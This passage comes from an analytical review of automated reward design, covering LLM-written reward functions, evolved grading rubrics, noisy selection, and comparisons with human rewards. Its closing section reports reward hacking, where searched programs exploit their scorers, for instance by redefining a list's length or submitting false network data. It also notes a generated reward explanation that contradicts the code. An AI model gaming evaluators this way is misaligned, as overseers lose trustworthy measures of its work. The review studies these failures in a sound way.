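Training the proposer therefore added 2.7 points over random search. GPT-4o wrote better rewards at first, with an average accuracy of 76.9% against 75.1% for the proposer, but it didn't improve over the seven steps. Its prompt included scores but not the training statistics that Eureka's reward reflection provides, so this was a weaker method than Eureka. The largest gains were on new kinds of ALFWorld task, but random search was tested only on GSM8K, so it's unknown how much of those gains it would have found.

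### Does the proposer overfit its validation split?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the search doesn't overfit the validation set, because the average validation and test scores of the inner policies rise together over the outer steps. Memorization is unlikely because a formula over four signals can't store the answers to particular questions, and the proposer learns from at most 128 scores.

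The rising averages are weak evidence, though, because the average also rises when the proposer just stops writing broken programs. In one ALFWorld run, the average validation score went from 0.44 to 0.87 within four outer steps. Three of the first eight programs scored 0 and a fourth scored 0.023, but the best already scored 0.895. The best program in the second step scored 0.898, so the proposer had mostly learned to avoid failures.

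The scores are also too noisy to rank the programs that work. The proposer wrote g₁ + g₂g₃/2 − g₄/3 in both the second and fourth steps, and it scored 0.859 and then 0.898. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a validation score separates failing programs from working ones better than it ranks the working ones. Choosing the highest of dozens of such scores favours lucky runs, so the winner's validation score is probably too high and the choice among good rewards is partly arbitrary. The reported test results aren't inflated by this, since they come from fresh policies and separate data.

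Performance on a random fifth of the training data also can't show how a reward affects new kinds of task. DERL's largest gains were on such tasks, even though the outer loop never selected for transfer to them.

### Fifty rewards for grade-school mathematics

*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) used a search closer to Eureka's. Kimi K2, a language model from Moonshot AI, wrote ten reward functions in Python in each of five rounds. The researchers added each function to three fixed rewards for format and correct answers, then trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on the combined reward for 500 GRPO steps on GSM8K. Kimi K2 then received a ranked list of all earlier rewards with their scores.

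| Training reward | Accuracy on GSM8K | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three fixed rewards only | 43.8% | 0.609 |
| Fixed rewards plus the best new one | 64.9% | 0.787 |
| Fixed rewards plus the best set of five | 66.0% | 0.795 |
| Fixed rewards plus five random ones | 2.4% | 0.047 |

The researchers ranked rewards by F1 to balance correct answers against usable formatting. But under their definitions, F1 equals 2a/(1 + a), where a is accuracy, so ranking by F1 gives the same order as ranking by accuracy.

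They also ranked the rewards on the GSM8K test set, so none of these scores is from held-out data. With 1,319 questions, an accuracy near 65% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Picking the best of 50 rewards could therefore inflate the top score by a few points, much less than the 22-point gain.

Formatting is a more serious complication. When the researchers also accepted answers outside the required tags, the score for a set of three new rewards rose from 58.5% to 67.7%, level with the best set of five at 67.3%. They did not rescore the policy trained on the fixed rewards alone, so some of its 22-point deficit may also come from answers outside the tags.

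The best single reward gives 3 points for at least three lines of reasoning, whatever they contain. Blank lines don't count, but a policy could pad its reasoning with filler lines. Ahmadi and colleagues checked for this and found that correct responses had more lines than incorrect ones (6.5 against 5.5) and that more of those lines contained arithmetic. This is evidence against the crudest kind of padding, but a comparison with the policy trained without the reward would have been more informative.

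Other rewards failed badly. One subtracted a point whenever the correct answer appeared in the reasoning, to discourage copying. The policy learned to leave the correct number out of its reasoning and guess, and it scored 5.5%. Another gave a large bonus for short reasoning before the policy could solve the problems, and accuracy fell to 3.0%.

The random set of five included the bonus for short reasoning, which mostly explains its collapse. Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop drives the gain, but this control shows only that someone must filter out harmful rewards. The mean F1 rose from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the fifth, but one reward from the second round had already reached 0.779. A search of 50 independent attempts would test whether the feedback helps.

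### Costly runs and fitness scores made of text

Eureka's simulator ran many copies of a robot at once, which made up to 400 training runs per task practical. Language models are slower to train because every attempt requires generating a long text. DERL's mathematics runs took up to 3.5 hours each, and eight ran in parallel on separate sets of processors. Ahmadi and colleagues completed 50 runs in about 40 hours on one graphics card by keeping each run short and training only 2.8% of the model's parameters.

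Searches can save compute by trying fewer rewards. On GSM8K, DERL did as well with four programs per step as with eight. Cheng and colleagues also suggest searching with a small policy and using the winning reward to train a larger one, but they haven't tested this. The best rewards for simulated humanoids depended heavily on the learning algorithm, so a reward found with a small model may not work as well for a larger one.

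A simulator can measure whether a robot hand has turned a cube, but a language model's fitness usually comes from a program or another model that reads its text. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives full credit to lucky guesses and to faulty reasoning that ends in the right number. If the policy can exploit a flaw in the checker, the outer loop will favour rewards that teach the policy to do so.

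DERL and the reward search by Ahmadi and colleagues used policies of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. AI companies have far more compute and many tasks with checkable answers, so they could run similar searches on larger models. These two studies are not evidence that companies do so, or that the gains would persist at that scale.

### Evolving the grading rubric

Many requests, such as health questions, have no single correct answer to check against. Developers often score responses to them with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A second language model, the judge, checks which criteria a response meets, and the weighted result becomes the training reward. A search can then change the criteria the way Eureka changes reward code.

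Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) say in *Rubrics on Trial* that the ideal way to compare two rubrics is to train a policy on each and measure the quality of its responses, but that this takes too much compute. Instead, their system generates a response that meets a new criterion, edits it to violate the criterion, and asks a model which response is better. It then writes a strong response that violates the criterion, edits it to comply, and has the model compare the two. It keeps the criterion only if the model prefers the compliant response both times. The second comparison removes criteria such as "check the options in two separate steps", which a good answer can ignore.

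To test the idea, Yang and colleagues added harmful but plausible criteria to existing rubrics. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, a model that read only the rubrics identified the better rubric 40% of the time. Comparing responses raised this to 91%. They also proved that the substitute ranks rubrics the same way full training would, if training produces a policy that meets every criterion and otherwise changes as little as possible. The proof doesn't cover training that produces responses that only appear to the judge to meet the criteria, which may happen in practice.

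Other systems use different measures to choose rubrics:

- Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, train a rubric writer alongside the policy. It earns reward for separating good responses from bad ones, for varied criteria, for resembling an existing rubric, and for helping the policy revise its answers. A version without the existing rubric scores revisions on the writer's own criteria, so no outside measure remains.
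- *RubricEM* (2026) updates the judge's store of criteria with failures that appear in the policy's own attempts.
- *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) rewrites the prompt that generates rubrics. The aim is for the rubrics to score expert human writing above a model's. At first they favoured the model, and by the fourth revision they favoured the experts.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) evolves rubrics adversarially, then uses them to train three policies. Its rubrics led in 13 of 15 comparisons with other methods, but this training tested the finished rubrics and did not guide the search.

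These searches all score rubrics using signals that take less compute than training a policy and measuring its held-out score, which is how DERL scores its reward programs. Those signals can miss what happens during training.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench with a fixed rubric and had three stronger judges score its responses to separate questions. The training reward rose while the stronger judges' scores fell. Fan and Yoon also took 1,000 responses and deleted the content that a criterion required. The two training judges still credited 82.0% and 69.8% of the criteria they had previously marked as met.

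One method alternates between training the policy and revising the rubric. After each stage, it gives more weight to criteria that the policy often misses, but limits the increase so that an optional point cannot outweigh an essential one. A language model also proposes clearer wording for the rubric. The system accepts the new wording only if it brings the judge's decisions closer to held-out reference judgments and a separate review finds the meaning unchanged. The judge must also confirm that the response contains the required content and supports it.

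On PubMedQA, a test of medical questions, the full method raised accuracy by 6.0 to 20.4 points over training with a fixed judge, depending on the model. The method also rewards responses that let a small reader model answer factual questions, so this gain doesn't isolate the effect of evolving the rubric.

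## How machine-designed rewards differ from human-written ones

Most of the searches described so far compared their rewards with human-written ones using the trained agents' scores. Scores show which reward worked better but not how the two differ. The comparison also depends on how much care went into the human-written rewards, and this is best documented for driving.

### How people write rewards for driving

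Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving agents. They examined ten closely and had to ask the researchers for details, because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. The eight teams that explained how they designed their rewards had all written a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, and adjusted the weights or terms until the agent drove well enough. This trial and error is a search over reward functions, and it can overfit as an automated search can.

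Standard textbooks advise designers to reward the outcome they want, not the behaviour they think will lead to it. At least 13 of the 19 papers included shaping terms that ignore this advice, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. These terms can discourage good driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, but none separated it from the task reward or discussed whether it changed the best policy. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts driving rewards into terms for safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules. It also criticizes how designers combine these terms and how little their rewards account for the driving context.

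Knox and colleagues then compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash a higher return.

For example, suppose a car earns 10 points per kilometre and loses 3 for a crash. If it crashes halfway through a one-kilometre trip, it scores 5 − 3 = 2 points, while a parked car scores 0. With a penalty of 15, the parked car scores higher, but very dangerous driving can still beat parking. A car that averages L kilometres between crashes earns 10L points for every 15 it loses, so it outscores a parked car whenever L is above 1.5. For driving to outscore parking only when there is less than one crash per 100,000 kilometres, the penalty would have to be a million points.

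None of the nine rewards required a car to crash less often than the researchers' rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Even the strictest gave a positive return to a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that estimate. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The calculations also ignore discounting, although nearly all of the papers used it in training.

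One reason to keep crash penalties small is that an inexperienced agent penalized too heavily for crashing may learn not to drive at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy or raising the penalty gradually as the agent improves. A similar schedule emerged in DeepMind's Capture the Flag population, where the outer loop doubled the penalty for conceding a capture during training, though no one had programmed it to do so.

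### Measuring agreement between two rewards

Two reward programs can look different and still pay the same amounts. Ma and colleagues therefore compared what Eureka's rewards and the human ones paid for the same events, on the nine Isaac Gym tasks:

1. Train an agent on a Eureka reward and keep every transition from its training.
2. Compute the Eureka reward and the human reward for each transition.
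3. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the two lists of numbers.

A Pearson correlation of 1 means that one reward is a rising straight-line function of the other, 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means a falling straight line. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated weakly with the human ones and still produced better agents. The correlation tended to be lower on tasks with more variables. Ma and colleagues suggest that human rewards are further from optimal on hard tasks, which leaves more room for a different reward to do better. The correlation may also be lower because more variables allow more ways to write a reward, good or bad.

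Two weakly correlated rewards can still encourage the same behaviour. For example, one reward might be −d, where d is the distance to a target, and the other exp(−20d), the kind of formula that Eureka's prompt recommends. Both rank every state in the same order, but if d is spread evenly between 0 and 1, their correlation is only 0.52, because the exponential is nearly flat except close to the target.

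Strongly correlated rewards can still lead to different behaviour. In the corridor example, shaping weights of 0.25 and 0.30 give almost perfectly correlated rewards, but the best policy walks to the goal under the first and moves back and forth under the second. The correlation is also measured only on transitions from agents trained on Eureka's rewards, so it leaves out situations that only an agent trained on the human reward would reach.

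Field and colleagues found a similar level of agreement in Text2Touch. The best reward from each of their five language models had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.47 with the human-written one.

### A negative correlation

One Eureka reward for turning an object in a simulated hand had a correlation of −0.26 with the human reward, yet the agent trained with it got a normalized score of 1.45, where 1 is the human level. Ma and colleagues present such cases as evidence that Eureka can discover counterintuitive principles, but the code of this reward suggests a less flattering explanation.

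The simulator stores an orientation as four numbers, and each orientation has two versions with opposite signs. GPT-4 multiplied the object's four numbers by the target's and added up the results. The sum c is 1 or −1 when the orientations match and 0 when they are 180 degrees apart. The rotation term is

exp(−0.5 × min(c, 1 − c))

A comment in the code states that the minimum keeps the value between 0 and 1, but it can go down to −1. The term therefore pays:

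| Angle between object and target | Signs agree (c positive) | Signs differ (c negative) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees (on target) | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| 60 degrees | 0.94 | 1.54 |
| 120 degrees | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| 180 degrees | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the signs differ, the reward correctly rises as the object approaches the target. When they agree, an object facing exactly the wrong way gets the same reward as one on target, and turning it toward the target lowers the reward at first.

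The fingertip term has a similar flaw. A fingertip within 0.1 of the object's centre gets less than 1, while one farther away gets exactly 1. A separate penalty of 0.5 applies unless all the fingertips are close. With the rotation term at 1, a hand gets 0.5 if every fingertip is far away, but only 0.41 if every fingertip is at a distance of 0.09.

The agent still learned to turn the object, possibly because of Eureka's fixed success bonus. If this agent received it, the bonus would have supplied the information about the correct orientation that the rotation term often lacked. The good score would then show that the agent could learn despite a faulty formula, not that the formula contained a new principle.

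The other published example is more favourable to Eureka. Its reward for opening a cabinet had a correlation of −0.30 with the human reward and a normalized score of 11.98. It adds exp(20 × the drawer's opening) to two terms for gripping the handle, each worth at most 1. At the opening that counts as success, 0.39, the exponential is about 2,440. Transitions with a wide-open drawer therefore dominate the correlation, and its negative sign suggests that the human reward tended to be lower in those transitions. In this case, the difference from the human reward was probably an improvement.

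### Two rewards for one task

Ma and colleagues print a human reward and a Eureka reward for a task in which two hands push two blocks, each to its own goal. Without the code that surrounds it, the human reward is

(1.2 − D₁) + (1.2 − D₂) + (5 − 5g₁ − 5g₂)

where D₁ and D₂ are the summed distances from each hand's five fingertips to its block, and g₁ and g₂ are the distances from the blocks to their goals. Eureka's reward is

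0.25 [exp(−0.5a₁) + exp(−0.5a₂)] + 0.25 [exp(−0.1h₁) + exp(−0.1h₂)]

where a₁ and a₂ are the distances from an object to the two goals, and h₁ and h₂ are its distances from the two hands.

| | Human reward | Eureka reward |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the function | 39 | 5 |
| Inputs that affect the reward | 14 | 5 |
| Terms | 3 | 4 |
| Form | straight-line distances | exponentials of distances |
| Range | up to 7.4, no fixed minimum | between 0 and 1 |
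| Gain when an object moves from 0.2 away to one goal | 1.0 | 0.024 |
| Gain when a hand moves from 0.2 away to the object | 1.0 | 0.005 |

Both reward functions encourage hands to be near the blocks and blocks to be near the goals. The balance between the terms matters more than the overall scale. In the last rows, the human-written function gives equal reward for the two movements, while Eureka's gives almost five times as much for moving the object.

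The human code is much harder to read. It calculates a penalty for large actions but never uses it. It also contains disabled lines with an orientation term and several exponential versions of the reward, which Ma and colleagues take as signs of trial and error. But the function also ends episodes and counts successes, so its length overstates the complexity of the reward.

Eureka's version is short and clear enough that a likely mistake is easy to see. It measures one object's distance to both goals, although the task has two blocks. If the object variable holds the position of only one block, no term rewards the agent for moving the other.

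### Code length in Text2Touch

Field and colleagues measured code complexity for Text2Touch's 2,000 generated rewards, which could use more than 70 variables from the simulation. The table compares the human reward with the averages for the generated rewards they used in training. Halstead volume measures program size by the number and variety of operators and operands.

| Reward written by | Variables used | Lines of code | Halstead volume |
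|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 66 | 111 | 2,576 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6.3 | 22.6 | 301 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.6 | 22.5 | 233 |
| GPT-4o | 8.1 | 26.9 | 300 |
| o3-mini | 6.6 | 30.1 | 302 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.9 | 45.3 | 699 |

The paper's abstract describes the generated rewards as an order of magnitude shorter and simpler than the human-written ones. The human reward does have roughly ten times as many variables, but only two and a half to five times as many lines. If the human function also does bookkeeping, as the block-pushing one does, the difference in the rewards themselves is smaller still.

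All five models tended to write a weighted sum of a few separate terms for contact between hand and object, the object's position and orientation, and success. The human reward covers similar ideas but uses several overlapping terms for orientation and smooth movement. Some of that overlap may have helped, because the human reward gave the steadiest grip in simulation, though not on the real hand.

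A short reward isn't necessarily a good one. Even with the best prompt, the models' solve rate (the share of episodes with more than one success) ranged from 10% for Llama 3.1 to 84% for GPT-4o. People who see only the winning rewards will overestimate the quality of the rewards language models usually write.

### Starting from a human reward

Ma and colleagues also had Eureka improve human rewards. After removing unused variables from the human code, they treated the human reward as GPT-4's first-round output, trained an agent on it, and gave GPT-4 the usual summary of training. On several two-handed tasks, chosen to include good and bad human rewards, this version did better than both the human reward and Eureka starting from scratch.

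The largest published gain came on the kettle task, where a single round of revision raised the human reward's success rate from 11% to 91%. GPT-4 used the same 13 positions as the human designer but changed how the reward combined them.

In the human version, the term for bringing the spout to the bucket is active only when the five fingertips of each hand have a combined distance of less than 0.7 from their handle. During training, the left hand's average was 0.88, so the term was usually off. Turning it on could even cost the agent reward:

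| Situation | Spout term, human version | Spout term, GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| A hand is too far from its handle | 0 | 0 |
| Both hands close, spout 0.3 from the bucket | −0.1 | 2.0 |
| Both hands close, spout 0.05 from the bucket | 0.4 | 4.5 |

With the human reward, an agent that gripped both handles while the spout was still 0.3 away lost 0.1 from this term. GPT-4 kept the grip condition but gave 2 points for meeting it in the same situation. It also weakened the penalties for the hands' distances.

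Ma and colleagues hypothesize from such results that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. The kettle task fits this hypothesis well, as do earlier searches that changed only the weights in human templates, such as AutoRL, and the evolved weights that beat Quake's own points in Capture the Flag. The hypothesis would also explain why Eureka did better when it started from a human-written reward, since the human code showed GPT-4 which variables to use.

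However, the test doesn't separate the effect of the human reward's variables from that of its formulas, because GPT-4 received both. It might have benefited from the formulas even where they needed correction. Giving it only a list of the variables would show how much the choice of variables contributes. The feedback the human designers worked from is also unknown. If they had seen statistics for each term, as GPT-4 did, they might have noticed that the spout term was usually off.

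### Where human rewards win

*PCGRLLM* (Baek, Kim et al., 2025) compares human-written and generated reward functions for an agent that designs levels for a dungeon game. The agent edits a 16-by-16 grid one tile at a time, and its reward is meant to lead it to build a level that matches a short story. GPT-4o writes a reward function from the story, adjusts it based on the rewards it gives a random agent, and revises it based on the levels a trained agent builds. This cycle repeats six times.

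The table gives scores from 0 to 1, averaged over five runs. The first two stories are scored on whether the player meets the right enemies, and the last two on whether the level can be completed as described. The generated score is the highest from three ways of choosing which earlier reward to revise.

| Story | Human reward | Generated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Meet a bat, get the key, leave by the door | 1.000 | 0.144 |
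| Meet a bat and a scorpion, get the key, leave by the door | 0.369 | 0.249 |
| Get the key, open the door, reach the treasure behind it | 0.007 | 0.873 |
| Defeat the bat that holds the key, open the door, reach the treasure | 0.033 | 0.573 |

With scores normalized story by story, the human rewards averaged 0.422 and the best generated version averaged 0.420, but these similar averages hide an almost complete reversal across stories. Baek and colleagues conclude that human rewards do better when a level must meet several conditions, and generated ones do better when the task requires spatial reasoning, such as keeping the player and the treasure on opposite sides of a locked door.

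This doesn't fit neatly with the idea that people choose variables well but combine them poorly, which predicts the most trouble in stories with several conditions. But the evidence is limited, because there are only two stories of each type and the human results could reflect the effort or skill of whoever wrote those rewards. The generated scores also varied a lot between runs (0.573 ± 0.438 on the last story).

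Wang and colleagues also found no consistent winner when they compared hand-written rewards with generated and revised ones on their grid puzzles:

| Grid puzzle | No shaping | Hand-written | Generated and revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger door puzzle | 2.3% | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| Corridor puzzle | 11.7% | 29.2% | 86.7% |
| Unlock a door and fetch a box | 0.1% | 18.9% | 24.3% |
| Room with lava | 64.4% | 63.1% | 54.4% |
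| Four rooms | 27.2% | 17.7% | 23.3% |

Only the corridor puzzle shows a large difference between the two kinds of reward. In the last two rows, the agents did best without any shaping.

### What a reader can predict from a reward

Readable code helps people find some problems before training. Wang and colleagues describe a generated reward for the larger door puzzle that gave 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps earned 1 point wherever they led. A reader who compares this with the reward for finishing can see the risk. The trained agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time.

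Other behaviour is much harder to predict from the reward alone. The rewards from Eureka's written-feedback experiment are readable, but they contain no reference to the humanoid's squat jumps, duck walk or hopping. These gaits result from the reward, the body's physics and whatever the learning algorithm happens to find first.

The explanation that comes with a generated reward can also mislead. In one of the human-initialization examples, two hands throw and catch an object, and the human reward is

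exp(−10d) × exp(−0.2θ)

where d is the object's distance from its target and θ is the difference in orientation. GPT-4 wrote that it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation and leave the distance term unchanged. Its new reward was

exp(−12.5d) × exp(−0.1θ)

which is less sensitive to rotation and more sensitive to distance. The success rate rose from 33% to 64%, so a reader who trusted the explanation would have learned the wrong lesson from the improvement.

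Running a reward on chosen examples is a more dependable way to check it. The parked-car test needs only the rewards along two trips, so it would work on a reward that nobody can read. Knox and colleagues propose a similar check for bad behaviour that appears after training. It compares the return of a recorded attempt with the return of a version changed just enough to remove the fault. If the faulty version has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the fault. Readable code still helps people decide which examples to try and which line to correct.

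Lookup tables are even simpler to inspect than code. The reward for the hungry and thirsty agents has four numbers, and the one for the Capture the Flag agents has 13. A person can see every amount the agent could receive, and in a small world a program can calculate the best policy exactly. It can still be unclear why the numbers work. Only further experiments showed that agents learned to drink because of the 0.04 difference in reward between being thirsty and not thirsty while hungry. A table also can't distinguish situations that its designer left out, such as being ahead or behind in a match.

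Neural networks can take many more inputs, including an agent's whole history, and an outer loop can adjust all their parameters by gradient, but a person can't read the resulting reward function. Ma and colleagues criticize rewards that networks learn from demonstrations as black boxes for this reason. People can still study such a reward through its outputs, as Zheng and colleagues did by comparing the rewards their network gave an agent before and after the agent found a hidden goal. Correcting it is harder. A person could ask GPT-4 to put back the humanoid's missing torso penalty, but a network has no equivalent line of code to restore, so fixing the same fault would usually require more training.

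## What the outer loop optimizes and how it departs from the designer's intent

An outer loop ranks rewards by a score, and it's tempting to read that score as the quality of the reward. It measures something narrower. The loop trains a policy with one learning algorithm, one set of learning settings and a fixed amount of training, tests it in the environments it has, and records

score(R) = F(𝒜(R)) + noise

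Noise in the fitness estimate comes from random starting weights, random exploration and the limited number of test episodes. The outer loop can therefore select a reward because it suits that particular learner or because its training run was lucky. Even without either problem, a reward with high fitness may produce behaviour the designer doesn't want.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

The corridor example shows how strongly a reward can depend on the learner. An agent beside the goal gets w + 1 for walking in. If it steps back and forth forever, it gets γw / (1 − γ²). The two are equal at

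w = 1 / (γ/(1 − γ²) − 1)

which is 0.268 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 but only 0.021 when it is 0.99. If an outer loop settles on a weight of 0.2 with the lower discount factor, an agent with the higher one will dither on the same reward.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested how common this problem is in a version of the hungry-thirsty world with 200-step episodes. They built 5,196 rewards by choosing each of the four amounts from nine values and dropping rewards that obviously favour staying at the water. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward and counted the training steps on which the agents weren't hungry. Then they changed one learning setting, trained again and compared how the rewards ranked each time. In a second experiment, they compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards written by people.

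The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

| What changed | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
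| Algorithm, the other five pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

With a correlation of 0.1, two rankings put a pair of rewards in the same order only about 55% of the time. Some of this disagreement must be noise, because many of the rewards are probably close in quality and ten runs can't order them reliably. But the largest differences were real. One reward function gives 0.1 when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further runs, agents trained on it with a discount factor of 0.8 averaged about 94,000 fed steps, while those with 0.99 averaged about 12,600.

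Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience an hour to solve the task. Each participant chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The designers of the ten best agents earned a bonus. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain fitness reward, yet 97% of the participants shaped it. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

To look for overfitting, the researchers trained agents on each participant's rewards with three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. One person discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 with DDQN, a deep version of Q-learning, and submitted one that scored about 1,000. It is fairly easy to count as overfitting by this measure,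 since one better result among several rewards and three algorithms is enough.

Many of the submitted rewards also described the wrong task. The best policy under the reward matched the intended one in 25 of 30 cases when food and water were close together, but in only 14 when they were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues trace most of these errors to ranking the situations from best to worst and assigning rewards accordingly, as 83% of participants did. One reward function gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever for 0.3 per step, because walking to the food can take nine steps and the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the way.

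An outer loop would reject that last reward, because an agent that never eats has zero fitness. But nothing in the search penalizes a reward that suits only one learner, since the good fit raises its score. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once as part of the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. Reward search already does this by keeping fitness separate from the training reward. The recommendation also implies that a searched reward should be treated as one of its learner's settings and tested again if the learner changes. Another option is to score every candidate with several learners, which takes more compute.

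### Lucky runs

Suppose a search trains one policy on each of 16 equally good rewards, and chance alone makes the scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 17.7 points above the true value. If the designers retrain on the winning reward, the advantage disappears.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a more general formula. Suppose the measured scores of K candidates have standard deviation σ, and a share h² of their variance reflects real differences. If the candidates have no error in common, the best-looking one overstates its quality on average by

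(1 − h²) σ κ

where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.77 for 16 candidates and 2.43 for 80. With 16 equally good rewards, h² is 0 and the overstatement is the full 1.77σ. If half the variance is real, the winner looks 1.77σ better than average but is only 0.88σ better.

The value of h² varies a lot between tasks. On the larger door puzzle, Wang and colleagues estimate that the choice of reward explains 96% of the variance in success (uncertainty interval 66% to 100%). By the formula, the overstatement would be about 0.07σ at 96% and 0.6σ at 66%, though success rates on that puzzle are far from normally distributed. For simulated running and hopping, they found that more of the variance came from the training runs. On such tasks, a search gains less from extra candidates and more from extra runs per candidate.

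Noise also affects searches that accept a revision whenever it scores higher than the current reward. Suppose a revision is worse by e and the noise has standard deviation e. The search accepts the revision 16% of the time, and when it does, the revision appears better by about 0.5e on average. The search has about an 82% chance of accepting at least one of ten such revisions.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) directly tests this on exploration rewards found by search. During the search, each reward was scored on three training runs per task. The best reward from CMA-ES, the optimizer AutoRL used, scored 0.707, and the best from random search scored 0.610. The paper then rescores three finalists from each method on ten new random seeds per task. All three CMA-ES finalists scored lower, by an average of 0.13, which is more than CMA-ES's original lead. All three random-search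 finalists scored higher, by an average of 0.06.

Selection on noisy scores could explain why the CMA-ES rewards did worse on the new seeds, but not why the random-search rewards did better, since random search also picks its luckiest candidates. The new seeds may have been easier, in which case the measured drop understates how much the CMA-ES rewards lost. CMA-ES also adapts to the scores it receives, so if every candidate was scored on the same three seeds, it could have fitted its rewards to them.

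The experiments by Booth and colleagues contain a similar case. In ten runs, one reward averaged 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. After 30 more runs, added because the gap was so large, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap remained, but it was only about half as large as in the first ten runs.

The basic remedy is to retrain the finalists with new seeds. If the new scores are used to pick the winner, the choice again favours lucky runs, so the final report needs a third set of seeds. Eureka's five new runs per winning reward gave a fair estimate of that reward, but they couldn't recover a better reward that had been eliminated earlier because of an unlucky run. Running every candidate four times would halve the noise but take four times the compute.

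### Rewards that pay off late

A search can also reject a good reward function by evaluating it too early. This risk is greatest in population-based training (PBT), which compares agents soon after their settings change.

Learning rates provide the clearest measurement of the harm from short-sighted selection. Lowering the learning rate often gives a quick improvement but slows later progress, so a greedy search tends to lower it too early. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) changed population based training (PBT) so that part of the population was selected for how fast it improved. On ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, the new version beat ordinary PBT and matched a hand-tuned learning-rate schedule. On reinforcement-learning tasks, it also learned faster and performed better by the end of training. These results show that short-sighted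 selection can hurt performance, but they don't measure how much it hurts a search over reward weights.

Eureka is also greedy in that it continues from only one reward per round, so it may discard a reward that a later revision would have made excellent. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, tested this in a common framework called BIRD. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards for six published systems on simulated control tasks.

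The evidence is mixed on whether keeping a population of rewards helps. REvolve, which keeps one, was the strongest of the six systems on all but one group of tasks. But adding a larger population or separate islands to greedier systems brought no clear benefit. Only four of the 30 design choices tested clearly helped, and none of those four concerned how many rewards a search keeps. The researchers also built two new systems, which rank first and second overall. Both are greedy, but they replace the current reward only if the new one beats it. Most of these searches lasted five rounds, which leaves little time for a weak reward to develop into a strong one.

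The same study includes a control missing from the original Eureka experiments. On ten tabletop tasks, the researchers gave Eureka 80 candidates and varied how it divided them into rounds. A single round of 80 independent attempts did about as well as ten rounds of eight. With 16 candidates, a single round did worst on three tasks, while the other seven showed no clear pattern or a different one. Most of these tasks are easy for a current model, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from feedback on harder ones. But it suggests that, with enough attempts, the rounds add little, so greedy selection between them does little harm.

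### Gaming the fitness score

The problems so far arise when a reward function's score is a misleading estimate of its fitness. The fitness function itself can also be wrong, and then a better search finds more ways to exploit it.

This is easiest to see in searches that evolve programs directly. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, language models repeatedly rewrite a program and a fixed evaluation function scores each version. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The programs can't edit the evaluation function, but they control the answers they pass to it. One mathematician described a program that created a new type of list and redefined its length. An evaluation function that measures an answer by its length would then receive whatever number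 the program set.

Once such a trick scores well, selection spreads it. Oved and colleagues audited a search for transaction-scheduling programs. In its worst run, the 69 best distinct programs all used the same exploit, which left most transactions unscheduled. More than a third of all candidates in that run reached the exploit's score. Oved and colleagues also found a subtler case in a network data-transfer task, where the scorer calculated a plan's cost from network data that the program had submitted. Running the program again gave the same false cost, so only a comparison with the real network exposed the error.

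Some systems now use a separate checker to catch programs that exploit the scorer. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) had a second agent inspect every program after scoring and remove the ones that did this. The task was to maximize the sum of the radii of 26 circles fitted into a square. The best known answers are about 2.636, but without the checker, some programs scored above ten billion. For the comparison below, the researchers discarded any score above 3 from the runs without a checker.

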